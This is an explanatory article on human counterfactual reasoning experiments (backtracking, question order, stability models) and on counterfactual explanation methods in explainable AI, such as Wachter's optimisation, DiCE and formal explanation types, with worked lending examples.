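This machine has the same causal structure as Pearl's firing squad, with A as the captain, B and C as the riflemen and D as the prisoner's death. On the forward reading, D would still run if B were idle, because C keeps D going. On the backtracking reading, D would not run, because B can be idle only if A, and therefore C, is idle too.

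Experimenters can vary the machine by making D operate only if both B and C do, or by starting with every component idle and supposing that B had operated.

| At present | What D needs | Supposition | D, reading forward | D, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operating | B or C | B had not operated | operates | idle |
| All operating | B and C | B had not operated | idle | idle |
| All idle | B or C | B had operated | operates | operates |
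| All idle | B and C | B had operated | idle | operates |

In every row, a person's answer about A shows how they read the question, because only backtracking changes A. Their answer about D shows this only in the first and last rows.

### Wording that gives a reason for the supposed event

Sloman and Lagnado reported some of the best evidence for the forward reading in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (2002), and published a fuller article in 2005. They told students that A causes B, A causes C, B causes D, C causes D, and D definitely occurred. They then asked whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would have occurred. Of the students given this version, 80 per cent answered yes about D and 79 per cent about A, as the forward reading requires.

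Other students received the same problem with each causal statement reworded as a conditional, such as "if A then B" in place of "A causes B". Only 57 per cent of them answered yes about D and 36 per cent about A. The 238 students in the experiment also answered questions about a robot that starts when it receives at least 100 units of light. A prism splits a beam of 500 units into two equal beams, and each strikes a solar panel connected to the robot. In the causal version, 80 per cent said that the robot would have started if one beam had missed its panel, and 71 per cent said that the original beam would still have shone through the prism.

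These questions did not explain why the supposed event failed to happen. When Sloman and Lagnado repeated the robot problem with 20 other students and a slightly different description, only 55 per cent of those who saw the causal version said that the original beam would still have shone. Sloman and Lagnado accepted that denying this was not entirely unreasonable, since the light might have missed the panel because nobody had switched the beam on. In a further version, a lead barrier blocked the light, and 75 per cent said that the beam would still have shone. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance.

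Their last experiment is clearer. They told 78 students that all rocketships have two components, A and B, and that A causes B to operate. Half considered what would happen if a component "were not operating", and half what would happen if it "were prevented from operating".

| Question | "Not operating": yes | "Prevented from operating": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Without B, would A still operate? | 68% | 89% |
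| Without A, would B still operate? | 2.6% | 5.3% |

The second row shows that the students understood which component drove the other. In the first row, the word "prevented" led more of them to keep A unchanged, because it implies that something outside the rocketship stopped B.

A single word can also suggest a cause inside a component. In *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, Edwards and Rips (2012) gave 32 students eight versions of the four-component machine. Half the students considered what would have followed if a component "had not operated", and half if it "had failed". For each of the other components, they answered that it would have operated (scored 1), would not have operated (−1), or might or might not have (0). On the questions where the two readings lead to different answers, the average score was −0.27 for "had not operated", which leans towards backtracking, and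 0.17 for "had failed".

The students also explained their answers. In the "had not operated" group, 65 per cent of the explanations used backward reasoning from the idle component to its causes, compared with 32 per cent in the "had failed" group. One student wrote, "If B wasn't operating that would mean A wasn't working". Students said that causes do not depend on their effects in 9 per cent of the explanations in the first group and 25 per cent in the second.

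However, "failed" did not produce a clear forward reading, as the average of 0.17 was not reliably different from zero. In a second experiment, another 32 students chose the best explanation of why the component had not operated. The "failed" group chose a broken component, a broken connection or outside interference only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the other group. Both groups preferred explanations in which the machine worked as described, such as A having been idle.

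### How reliable and how surprising

The reliability of the connections also affected the students' answers. If A always made B operate, they tended to infer that A would not have operated if B had not. If A only usually made B operate, they tended to leave A operating and explain that the connection had failed this time. An unreliable connection lets people suppose a different event without changing its cause or breaking any rule.

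Rips (2010) had already studied these influences in four experiments with similar machines. He varied whether causes "always" or "usually" worked, whether an effect needed both of its causes or just one, and whether the causes were common or rare. People's answers about the causes changed with all three. Pearl's method cannot explain this, because it leaves the causes of a supposed event unchanged, however reliable or common they are.

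Dehghani and colleagues propose that people look for an explanation when a supposed event would be surprising given everything else they believe. Suppose that it is not raining, the streets are dry, and Bill has no umbrella. "If Bill were carrying an umbrella, the streets would not be wet" is true if we reason only from causes to effects, because carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. But a listener who wonders why Bill would be carrying one may conclude that it would be raining and the streets would therefore be wet.

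On this account, people can revise causes even when the connection is unreliable, as long as the supposed event is surprising enough, and Dehghani and colleagues report experimental evidence that they do. This fits with Edwards and Rips's results if the word "usually" made the failure of one component unsurprising enough to need no further explanation.

The need for an explanation can also affect questions about later events. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of asking whether the second Iraq war would have happened without the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even someone who does not think the attacks led directly to the war may answer differently depending on what they imagine would have prevented the attacks. Better airport security would have had little effect on policy towards Iraq, but a different history in the Middle East might have changed it greatly.

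### The order of the questions

Sloman and Lagnado found that about four in five students judged that A and D would have stayed the same. In a 2013 article, Rips and Edwards found that almost everyone who read "had not operated" denied that A or D would have operated, although the causal structure was the same. Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that Sloman and Lagnado always asked about D before A, whereas Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and most began with A.

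They first repeated the "had not operated" task with 40 people online. Each person answered 72 questions about eight machines, and their average answers correlated at 0.92 with the original answers. For the machine where D needs both B and C, 24 people reasoned backward from B's not operating to its causes, and 8 reasoned forward to its effects.

In the main experiment, 320 people each answered questions about one machine with reliable connections. Half answered questions about A, then C, then D, and half answered them in the reverse order. The computer locked each answer before showing the next question.

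| Pattern across all three answers | A first | D first |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with backtracking | 36 of 160 | 15 of 160 |
| Consistent with the forward reading | 42 of 160 | 68 of 160 |
| Consistent with neither | 82 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

Asking about the effect first more than halved the number of people who backtracked throughout. As expected, question order reliably changed answers about D only in the machines where D's state depends on the reading (the first and last rows of the earlier table).

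The largest group in both columns followed neither reading, so people can't simply be divided into those who backtrack and those who don't. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people consider one part of the machine at a time. Someone who has just answered that D would operate without B has to suppose that C would operate, since nothing else could drive D. When then asked about A, they must suppose either that A operates but inexplicably fails to start B, or that A is idle and C starts by itself. Answers about A were closer to "might or might not" than answers about C or D were.

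Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, offer another explanation, based on what listeners expect from a question. If B's absence told us nothing about A, it would be odd to ask "If B had been absent, would A have been present?" A listener may therefore assume that B's absence is meant as a clue about A. When the question follows one about an effect of B, it makes sense as a contrast, and the listener can answer that A would have been the same.

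### How much of the actual world carries over

Lucas and Kemp's model puts a number on how much people keep of what actually happened. Pearl's method carries every background condition over to the supposed world. In Lucas and Kemp's model, each one carries over with probability s, which they call stability. Otherwise the reasoner draws it afresh according to how common it is. For a condition that is either present or absent:

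chance that it is present in the supposed world = s × (1 if it is actually present, 0 if not) + (1 − s) × its usual chance

At s = 1, everything carries over from what happened to the supposed world, while at s = 0 the reasoner ignores what happened and treats the supposed world as a new case.

Their first experiment shows how the stability parameter s affects the model's predictions. Participants read about a mouse that has hormones A and B. Only a very small number of mice have each hormone, and neither hormone affects the other. Participants judged how likely the mouse would have been to have B if it had lacked A. They took "a very small number" to mean about 10 per cent, so the usual chance of B is 0.10. With s = 0.53, the best-fitting value across all the experiments, the model predicts 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.10 = 0.58. It would predict 1 at s = 1 and 0.10 at s = 0.

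Lucas and Kemp converted people's yes or no answers and confidence ratings into probabilities. These averaged 0.53 when participants were asked to suppose that someone had observed A to be absent, and 0.72 when they were asked to suppose that the mouse had eaten a food that prevents A. The model predicts the same probability in both cases. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some participants suspected a hidden common cause of the two hormones, in which case seeing that A was absent would make B less likely.

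The model treats a supposed observation differently from a supposed intervention. Take the bacon, the smoke alarm and the neighbours again, this time with a 0.9 chance that someone cooks bacon and a 0.9 chance that air currents carry the smoke to the alarm. Someone did cook bacon, and the alarm sounded. If the alarm had been silent, would there have been any bacon? With s at 0.5:

1. In the supposed world, the chance that someone cooks bacon is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The chance that the air currents are right is also 0.95.
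2. If someone had disabled the alarm, its silence would say nothing about the bacon. The chance of bacon stays at 0.95.
3. If someone had merely observed that the alarm was silent, then either there was no bacon or the smoke did not reach it. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it is silent with probability 0.0975. Bacon with no alarm has probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The chance of bacon, given the silence, is 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49.

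The same model therefore backtracks in step 3 but not in step 2. People showed the same difference when they reasoned about a chain of three hormones. They were more likely to say the first hormone was still present when a special food had prevented the second than when someone had observed that the second was absent. This repeats a finding from Sloman and Lagnado's 2005 article.

Another experiment is evidence against the idea that people consider only the smallest possible change. Hormones A and B can each produce C, and almost all mice have both A and B, but one mouse has none of the three. People were asked whether this mouse would have had A and B if it had had C. Either hormone alone would be enough to explain C, so a theory of smallest changes predicts a probability of one half for each. People judged each hormone more likely to be present than absent. They seem to balance closeness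 to the actual mouse against what most mice are like.

Across their six experiments, Lucas and Kemp compared their model's predictions with people's average answers and did the same for its rivals.

| Model | Correlation with average answers |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's, with partial carry-over | 0.95 |
| A weighted mixture of full carry-over and none | 0.83 |
| Rips's model of smallest changes | 0.70 |
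| No carry-over | 0.66 |
| Pearl's, with every supposition an intervention | 0.21 |

The low figure for Pearl's method is partly unfair. The method often gives an answer of exactly 0 or 1, which the average answer of many hesitant people will rarely match, and it isn't meant to describe psychology. But when Lucas and Kemp allowed for random guessing, its errors were still more than twice as large as those of their own model. Their model also fit more than half of the participants better than any rival did.

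There are reasons for caution. The comparison includes only 64 of the 111 people who took part in the counterfactual tasks, because the others got at least one check question wrong. On the data from Rips's four experiments, Lucas and Kemp's model did about as well as Rips's own (0.86 against 0.85), though with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Lucas and Kemp also used a single value of s throughout, but they point out that a fuller model could vary it between conditions to allow for earlier findings that people more readily mentally undo events within someone's control.

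The model also does not predict that the order of questions matters. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, added memory to the model and tested it on the answers of Gerstenberg and colleagues' 320 participants. In their version, a person who has answered one question may treat that answer as a fact about the supposed world when answering the next. The model fit best when it assumed that people keep each earlier answer with probability 0.66.

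They then compared four models by fitting each to seven of the eight experimental conditions and predicting the eighth. Lower scores mean smaller errors, and random answers would score 83.2.

| | Remembers earlier answers | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Allows backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Interventions only | 72.2 | 77.2 |

Navarre and colleagues conclude that people always backtrack, but sometimes only as far as a cause that nobody has mentioned. Someone who has said that the prisoner would have died even if rifleman B had not shot will infer that the captain still gave the signal and that B must have ignored it. This looks like Pearl's intervention because the captain's signal stays the same, but the person has explained B's behaviour by a change in its background conditions.

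That makes it harder to tell the two readings apart by experiment. A forward reading and a backtracking one that stops at "B ignored the signal" give the same answers about the captain, the other rifleman and the prisoner. The model also requires the assumption that connections can fail. In the model, the connection from A to B has a strength of 0.59, although in the experiment's machines A always made B operate. Perhaps people don't fully believe in machines that never fail, but the new analysis used no new participants, so it cannot test this.

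### Predicting effects and diagnosing causes

Backtracking resembles diagnosis, except that the effect is only supposed. People's judgements about real causes and effects also depend on the direction of reasoning.

Tversky and Kahneman (1980), in *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty*, asked which is more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Many people correctly answered that the two are equally probable, but of the rest, far more chose the first than the second. Suppose that 30 of 100 mothers and 30 of their 100 daughters have blue eyes, and that in 20 pairs both do. Then both probabilities are 20 out of 30. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people find it easier to reason from causes to effects, and are more confident when they do.

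Judgments that come easily are not always accurate. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) reported one study with mental health professionals and two with students. Participants paid little attention to other possible causes when they judged how likely an effect was given one of its causes, but took them into account when they judged how likely the cause was given the effect.

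To illustrate the size of the error, suppose that 30 per cent of a clinic's patients have depression, and that depression makes 60 per cent of those who have it lethargic. Other things, such as poor sleep or anaemia, independently make half of all patients lethargic.

If a patient's depression fails to make her lethargic with probability 0.4, and all other causes together fail to with probability 0.5, then she avoids lethargy with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and is lethargic with probability 0.8. Someone who considers only the depression will put the probability of lethargy at 0.6.

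Patients with both depression and lethargy make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all patients, and lethargic patients without depression make up 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The probability that a lethargic patient has depression is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 0.41. Someone who ignored other causes of lethargy would conclude that every lethargic patient has depression, but few people would make this mistake because it is so clearly wrong.

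| Share of patients whom other causes make lethargic | Lethargy, given depression | The same, ignoring other causes | Depression, given lethargy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The table also shows that neither prediction nor diagnosis is always more probable. If the effect has no other possible causes, the diagnosis is certain and the prediction is not, but if it has many, the prediction is more probable.

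Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman tested this pattern in *Asymmetries in Predictive and Diagnostic Reasoning* (2011). They chose scenarios with strong and weak alternative causes. They asked people for predictions and diagnoses, and for the estimates needed to calculate them, such as how often the effect occurs without the cause. People's diagnoses were close to what their own estimates implied. Their predictions fitted less well, because people neglected the alternative causes. Three further experiments ruled out the possibility that people had misunderstood the prediction question.

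People's attention to alternative causes in diagnosis may also explain why wording affects backtracking. "Had failed" suggests a fault inside the component, which competes with the explanation that A was idle. People are more likely to infer that A was idle when the wording is "had not operated", which doesn't suggest a competing cause. Edwards and Rips similarly conclude that people's explanation of the supposed event guides what they infer from it.

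Neglecting other causes would lead to more mistakes in judging a forward counterfactual such as "If she had not been depressed, she would not have been lethargic". In the invented clinic, 80 of every 100 patients with depression are lethargic. Other causes would have made 50 of those 80 lethargic anyway, so the counterfactual is true of only 30. Someone who overlooks those causes will think it true of all 80. Fernbach and colleagues asked about probabilities rather than counterfactuals, so their results do not show how often people make this mistake.

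## How AI explanation methods answer "what if" and "what would it take"

Designers of AI products need to know which questions an explanation should answer. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) collected such questions in an "XAI Question Bank" in *Questioning the AI*. They started from algorithms rather than users, listing the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce and identifying the question each kind answers. They took "How?", "Why?", "Why not?" and "What if?" from earlier research on other software, and found that the algorithms could answer two more. "How to be that?" asks what would have to change for a case to get a different output. "How to still be this?" asks what could change without altering the output, so its answer is a semifactual. Questions about training data, outputs and performance brought the number of categories to nine.

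They then interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM, nearly all from different product teams. The interviewees listed questions their users ask and discussed cards showing the categories. Of the 170 user questions, 124 fitted the nine categories, but only three were about changed inputs or how to get another output. "Why?" and "Why not?" often ranked at the top.

This may mean that users care little about counterfactuals, or that they had rarely seen software answer such questions, since few commercial products could. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because designers from a single company spoke on the users' behalf. Some designers did want what-if answers. One complained that a popular method could explain that trousers would not sell because they were boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would sell better.

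Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match these questions to methods. For "What if?" they list partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects and individual conditional expectation curves, which all plot a model's output against one of its inputs. For "How to be that?" they list programs, such as DiCE, that search for a changed input with a different output. DiCE can return several such inputs at once.

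### Running the model forward

To answer a single what-if question, a program enters the changed value and runs the model. An individual conditional expectation curve does this for a whole range of values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give the procedure:

1. Choose one feature (an input variable), such as income.
2. Take one case from the data and keep its other features at their actual values.
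3. Replace its income with each income that occurs in the data, run the model each time, and plot the outputs as a curve.
4. Do the same for every other case, so that each has its own curve.

For the lender that scores applicants by 0.5 × income + savings and accepts a score of 30, the curves of two applicants would pass through these points:

| Income | Score with savings of 5 | Score with savings of 15 |
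|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 50 | 30 | 40 |

The curves are parallel because the formula adds the two amounts, so an extra 10 in income gives everyone 5 more points. Curves with different shapes show that the effect of one feature depends on another.

A partial dependence plot shows only the average of the curves for individual cases, so it can mislead someone who asks a "what if" question about their own case. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of a feature X₂ if another feature, X₃, was zero or more, and fell by 5 if X₃ was negative. About half the cases were of each kind, so the rises and falls cancelled out. After they trained a model on these data, the average curve was nearly flat, as if X₂ did not matter, while the individual curves showed that it mattered in every case. They found a milder version of this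 effect in a model of house prices around Boston. The average curve hardly changed with the age of the homes, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

A reader can also use one of these curves to answer an inverse question, by finding the income at which the score reaches 30. When several features can change at once, a program has to search for the answer.

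### Searching from the wanted outcome

The first search method of this kind came from the 2014 work on adult websites. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, wanted a minimal set of words whose removal would change the program's decision. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes a version of their search:

1. Remove each word on its own and run the model on the words that remain.
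2. If one removal changes the decision, stop and report that word.
3. Otherwise, take the removal that moved the score furthest towards the other decision, and try it together with each remaining word.
4. Keep adding words in this way until the decision changes.

Suppose a program gives four words on a page 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and flags any page with 5 or more. The page has 10 points, and removing any one word leaves at least 6. The search therefore tries removing a second word along with the 4-point word. Removing the 3-point word too leaves 3 points, and removing the 2-point word instead leaves 4, so either pair explains the flag. For models that add up points like this, the search always finds a smallest possible set. For other models, the set may include unnecessary words.

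Wachter and colleagues thought that this method would not extend easily to quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) disagree in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, pointing out that a program can "remove" any piece of evidence by replacing it with a default value. Suppose a bank's program flags a card payment made abroad. If replacing the location with the cardholder's own country removes the flag, the location explains the flag. Replacing values this way shows which facts mattered, but not how much more income a loan applicant would have needed.

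Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem, which means finding the input that makes a certain quantity as small as possible:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the actual input, here an income of 40 and savings of 5.
- x′ is the changed input that the program is looking for.
- f is the model, so f(x′) is its output for the changed input.
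- y′ is the wanted output, here a score of 30.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the penalty for missing the wanted output.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the changed input.
- λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts compared with the distance.
- "arg min over x′" means the x′ that gives the smallest total, and "max over λ" means making λ as large as necessary.

Here the program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training adjusts the model to fit fixed data. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the output is close enough to the target.

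For the loan, let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes in income and savings. Raising the score by one point then takes a change of 1 in savings or 2 in income, so the program changes only the savings. If it adds s to savings, the total is λ(s − 5)² + s, which is smallest at s = 5 − 1/(2λ), or at s = 0 if that value is negative.

| λ | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
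| 10 | 9.95 | 29.95 |
| 100 | 9.995 | 29.995 |

The answer approaches savings of 10, which is 5 more than the applicant has, but never reaches it. The lender would refuse an applicant with savings of 9.995, so the program has to round up and run the model on the result before reporting that those savings would have been enough.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran several search methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets and entered each answer into the model to check whether it changed the prediction. A software library's version of Wachter's method succeeded in 92 per cent of cases for models built from decision trees and 89 per cent for small neural networks. DiCE succeeded in almost every case.

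### What counts as a small change

The program recommended savings because of how it measured distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Suppose this is 20 for income and 4 for savings among the lender's applicants.

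| Change that brings the score to 30 | Plain distance | Distance divided by spread |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Savings up by 5 | 5 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Income up by 6, savings up by 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6/20 + 2/4 = 0.8 |

With plain distance the best answer is 5 more in savings, and with the adjusted distance it is 10 more in income. A third measure, Euclidean distance, squares the changes before adding them, so it favours several small changes over one large one. Without adjustment for spread, its best answer is an income of 42 and savings of 9. The lender's rule and the applicant are the same in all three cases.

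The choice of distance measure determines which changes count as small. When income and savings are both recorded in dollars, plain distance treats a thousand dollars of one as equal to a thousand dollars of the other. Changing the units changes the result. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of dollars and savings in thousands, an extra $10,000 of income would count as 1 and an extra $5,000 of savings as 5, so the program would recommend more income instead of more savings.

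Dividing by the spread solves the problem of units, but it treats a change as small whenever people commonly differ by that much. Incomes may vary widely because some applicants are surgeons and others are cleaners, but that does not make it easy for a cleaner to earn 10,000 more. The explanation also depends on who else applies. If the other applicants had similar incomes and very different savings, the same person would get an explanation about savings instead of income.

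Wachter and colleagues call their measure a sensible first choice that should be refined for each subject and task. They show how much the choice of measure matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.

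| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unadjusted | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unadjusted measure produced an impossible grade average because a change of five grade points counted the same as a change of five exam points. With the recommended measure, only the exam score changed.

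Lewis could check his ranking of possible worlds against the counterfactuals that people accept. A program's designers have no such judgements to check its distance measure against unless they ask the people concerned which changes they would consider small.

### One answer out of many

These searches start from the desired decision, but they evaluate each candidate input by running the model forward. The desired decision only guides which input to try next. The result is therefore still a forward conditional, which anyone with access to the model can test.

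There are often many answers. Ignatiev and colleagues define a complete counterfactual explanation, in the spirit of Lewis, as a list of all the nearest cases that get a different prediction, meaning those with the fewest changed features. For the models built from decision trees, the list had a median of 19 entries and a maximum of 17,697. These figures exclude the 428 predictions for which the computer did not finish the list within five minutes.

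An applicant who sees only one counterfactual does not learn about the others, one of which might be much easier to act on. They may also draw the wrong conclusion about a feature it leaves out. In the law school example, the counterfactuals found with the recommended measure changed both black students' race to white, along with their exam scores, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals changed only their exam scores, so a white student would not have learned from the explanation that race affected the network's predictions.

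A single answer also doesn't show which features must stay the same and which don't matter. Suppose another lender accepts anyone who has both a job and a guarantor, and anyone who owns a house. It refuses an applicant who has a job but no guarantor or house. A search may return "job, guarantor, no house", which doesn't tell the applicant whether they would still be accepted with a guarantor if they gave up the job.

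Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations such as "With a guarantor we would have accepted you, as long as you kept your job, whether or not you owned a house." Their program finds a minimal set of features to change, then works out which other features have to keep their values for the new prediction to hold. It needs no measure of distance. The median number of features to change was one, and the program took half a second or less for a typical prediction. In the tree models, an average of 58 per cent of the features could take any value without affecting the new prediction. In the neural networks this fell to about 20 per cent, so the guarantee covered fewer cases. The program returns only one of the possible sets of changes unless someone asks for more.

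### Ways of choosing

Designers who show only a few answers usually select them by one or more of four properties.

A sparse explanation changes few features, which makes it easier to read. Wachter and colleagues expected their recommended distance to produce sparse explanations, as it did for the law students. But in Ignatiev and colleagues' tests, the library's version of the method changed about 20 features on average, while DiCE changed about two. The library's version adjusts the features differently, so the result does not refute the original proposal, but it shows that a distance measure alone does not guarantee sparsity. Two explanations can also be equally sparse, since "10 more income" and "5 more savings" each change one feature.

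Plausibility means that the changed input resembles real cases. It matters most for images, where changing many pixels by imperceptible amounts can make a program give a picture a completely different label. The altered picture is extremely close to the original, but a camera would not produce it, and it explains little to a person. A very sparse answer can also be implausible, because real features often change together.

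Actionability restricts the answer to features that a person can change, which rules out age, for example. This restriction is essential for recourse, but it may leave no answer. Someone who wants to contest a decision may need the answers it excludes, such as one showing that the decision depended on race.

Diversity requires the answers in a set to differ, for instance by changing different features. For the loan, "10 more income" and "5 more savings" would be a diverse pair. If both are shown, the designer doesn't have to decide which change is smaller for this applicant. With dozens of features, however, the designer still has to choose which few answers to show.

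### Properties that exclude one another

These properties help to choose among answers of the same type. Amgoud and Cooper's *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* examines how many types there are. It proves which of its nine conditions for programs that generate counterfactuals are compatible. Its main example is a program that decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

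| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

The conditions lead to five types of counterfactual. A necessary reason is something about the case whose absence would change the decision, while a sufficient reason is something whose presence would change it. Each can be global, covering every case with the same decision, or local, covering one case. Local sufficient reasons are sceptical if they guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are, or credulous if they change the decision only in the case in question.

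The examples in this table explain why the program sends a friend who likes climbing to the mountain on a mild day.

| Type | What it claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without this gets the same decision | None (for the beach, it would be "hot") |
| Local necessary | Changing this to anything else, and nothing more, changes the decision | "mild"; "climbing" |
| Global sufficient | No case with this gets the same decision | "hot"; "reading"; "freezing and climbing" |
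| Local sufficient, sceptical | As for global sufficient, but using only values that are new to this case | "hot"; "reading" |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Making this change, and nothing more, changes the decision | "freezing"; "skiing" |

"Freezing" is a credulous reason because the program would send a climber to the cinema in freezing weather, but not a sceptical one, because it would still send a skier to the mountain.

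Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of conditions are impossible. All seven include the condition that the program always gives an answer, which they call Success. Three of them show what the conflict is about:

- A program cannot always answer, and use only the facts of the case, and guarantee that any change to those facts would alter the decision. If the friend likes reading and the weather is freezing, the program chooses the cinema. Changing the weather to mild leaves the decision the same, as does changing the activity to climbing, or changing both to mild and skiing. There is no necessary reason to report.
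- A program cannot always answer, and use only new values, and guarantee a different decision wherever those values occur. Suppose a shop gives a discount to customers who hold exactly one of its two cards. A customer with neither card would get the discount by taking either one, but neither card guarantees it, since customers with both get nothing.
- A program cannot always give a non-empty answer, and use only new values, and give the same answer to everyone who receives the same decision. "Savings of 10" is new to the loan applicant with savings of 5, but the lender also refuses someone who already has savings of 10 and an income of 20.

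A designer has to choose between a method that always gives an answer and one that gives stronger guarantees. Nearly all existing programs, including those that minimise a distance, produce credulous sufficient reasons. A reason of this type always exists if at least one input would get a different decision, but there may be none if answers are limited to actionable features.

In the loan example, a guarantee requires a higher income. "An income of 50" is a credulous reason because it is enough for someone with savings of 5 but not for someone with none. "An income of 60" is a sceptical reason because it brings 30 points by itself, whatever the savings. An applicant who expects to spend some savings before reapplying would be safer with the figure of 60, although it would never be the closest option under the distance measures above.

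When necessary reasons exist, Amgoud and Cooper think they suit people best, because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. They base this on earlier research showing that people like concise explanations, not on testing the five types with users. Necessary reasons work poorly for amounts. For example, the lender's refusal has none, because raising income from 40 to 41, savings from 5 to 6, or both would still leave the applicant short of 30.

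## Whether an explanation of an AI decision is about the model or about the world

Every method in the previous section changes a model's inputs and checks the output. "With an income of 50 we would have accepted you" is therefore a tested claim about the lender's model. An applicant may also use it to predict things nobody has tested, such as what will happen to their savings when they earn more, or whether they will be able to repay the loan.

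*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) mentions models that learned to detect a metal token that technicians use when they take X-rays. The token is a cause of such a model's prediction, because removing it from the image would change the prediction, but removing it would not change the patient's health.

A loan applicant can likewise ask several causal questions:

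- What would have changed the lender's decision?
- What would change my income and savings?
- What would make me more likely to repay?

Only the question about the decision concerns the model, and the lender can answer it by running the formula. The others concern the world.

### Running the model twice

A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. People who study causes in the world face this problem, but people who explain models do not. Shmueli and colleagues describe how researchers get round it by comparing group averages, and what assumptions this requires. For example, researchers must assume that nothing they failed to measure affects both who gets the treatment and how those people fare, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.

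A lender can run a model on the same applicant twice, once with an income of 40 and once with 50, and compare the outputs. This requires only that the lender can run the model and that it always gives the same output for the same input. A program searching for a change in the input that would produce a given output can therefore check every candidate, whereas a researcher estimating what would have happened to a person under different conditions may never be able to check the estimate for that person.

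Shmueli and colleagues classify the relationship in AI explanation as correlation, but they also write that a counterfactual explanation describes "what causes the model" to make a prediction. These statements are compatible because a model's inputs cause its output, while the pattern it learned from its training data may be only a correlation.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives the example of a bank where customers with very large savings rent safety deposit boxes and also get loans. A model trained on past applications may learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Beckers points out that it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent one. If the bank let this model make its decisions, renting a box would secure the loan, but the applicant would be no more able to repay it.

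### An objection and a reply

Chou and colleagues conclude from their review that current counterfactual methods "cannot promote causability", meaning how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding. They argue that the methods are not based on a formal theory of causation and so report spurious correlations.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, replies by applying such a theory, developed by Pearl and Woodward. The test is whether intervening on one input would change the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Baron says explicitly that he is looking for causes of the model's output, not causes in the system the model represents.

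An explanation that changes only the income passes this test directly, but one that changes several inputs needs another step. Suppose a lender accepts only people who have both a job and a guarantor, and an applicant has neither. Changing either fact alone would not reverse the decision. Baron treats the two as a single variable, "job and guarantor", and an intervention on that variable reverses the decision. The lack of a job and the lack of a guarantor are then each "part of a cause". Since any set of inputs can be combined in this way, Baron concludes that a counterfactual explanation always gives some causal information about the model.

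This guarantee is limited because Baron's definition can count an irrelevant input as part of a cause. Suppose a program changes an applicant's income to 50 and also changes their suburb, which the lender's formula ignores. The pair passes the test, and the suburb on its own does not, so by Baron's definition the suburb is part of a cause. Halpern's definition avoids this by requiring that a cause contain nothing superfluous. If Baron's definition included that requirement, the argument would show only that at least one of the changed inputs matters. That may not help a reader much when many inputs change at once, and one program in Ignatiev and colleagues' tests changed 20 on average.

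The test also ignores what happens inside the program. The lender refused one applicant over a missed payment, but that applicant's score would have been too low anyway. The test treats the missed payment and the low income as parts of one cause, even though the program never used the income.

Baron does not claim that counterfactual explanations give all the causes. If a program must report the smallest change, an input that matters only at more extreme values will not appear. A dishonest bank could even design its measure of distance so that any change of race counts as larger than any change of income, which would keep race out of every explanation.

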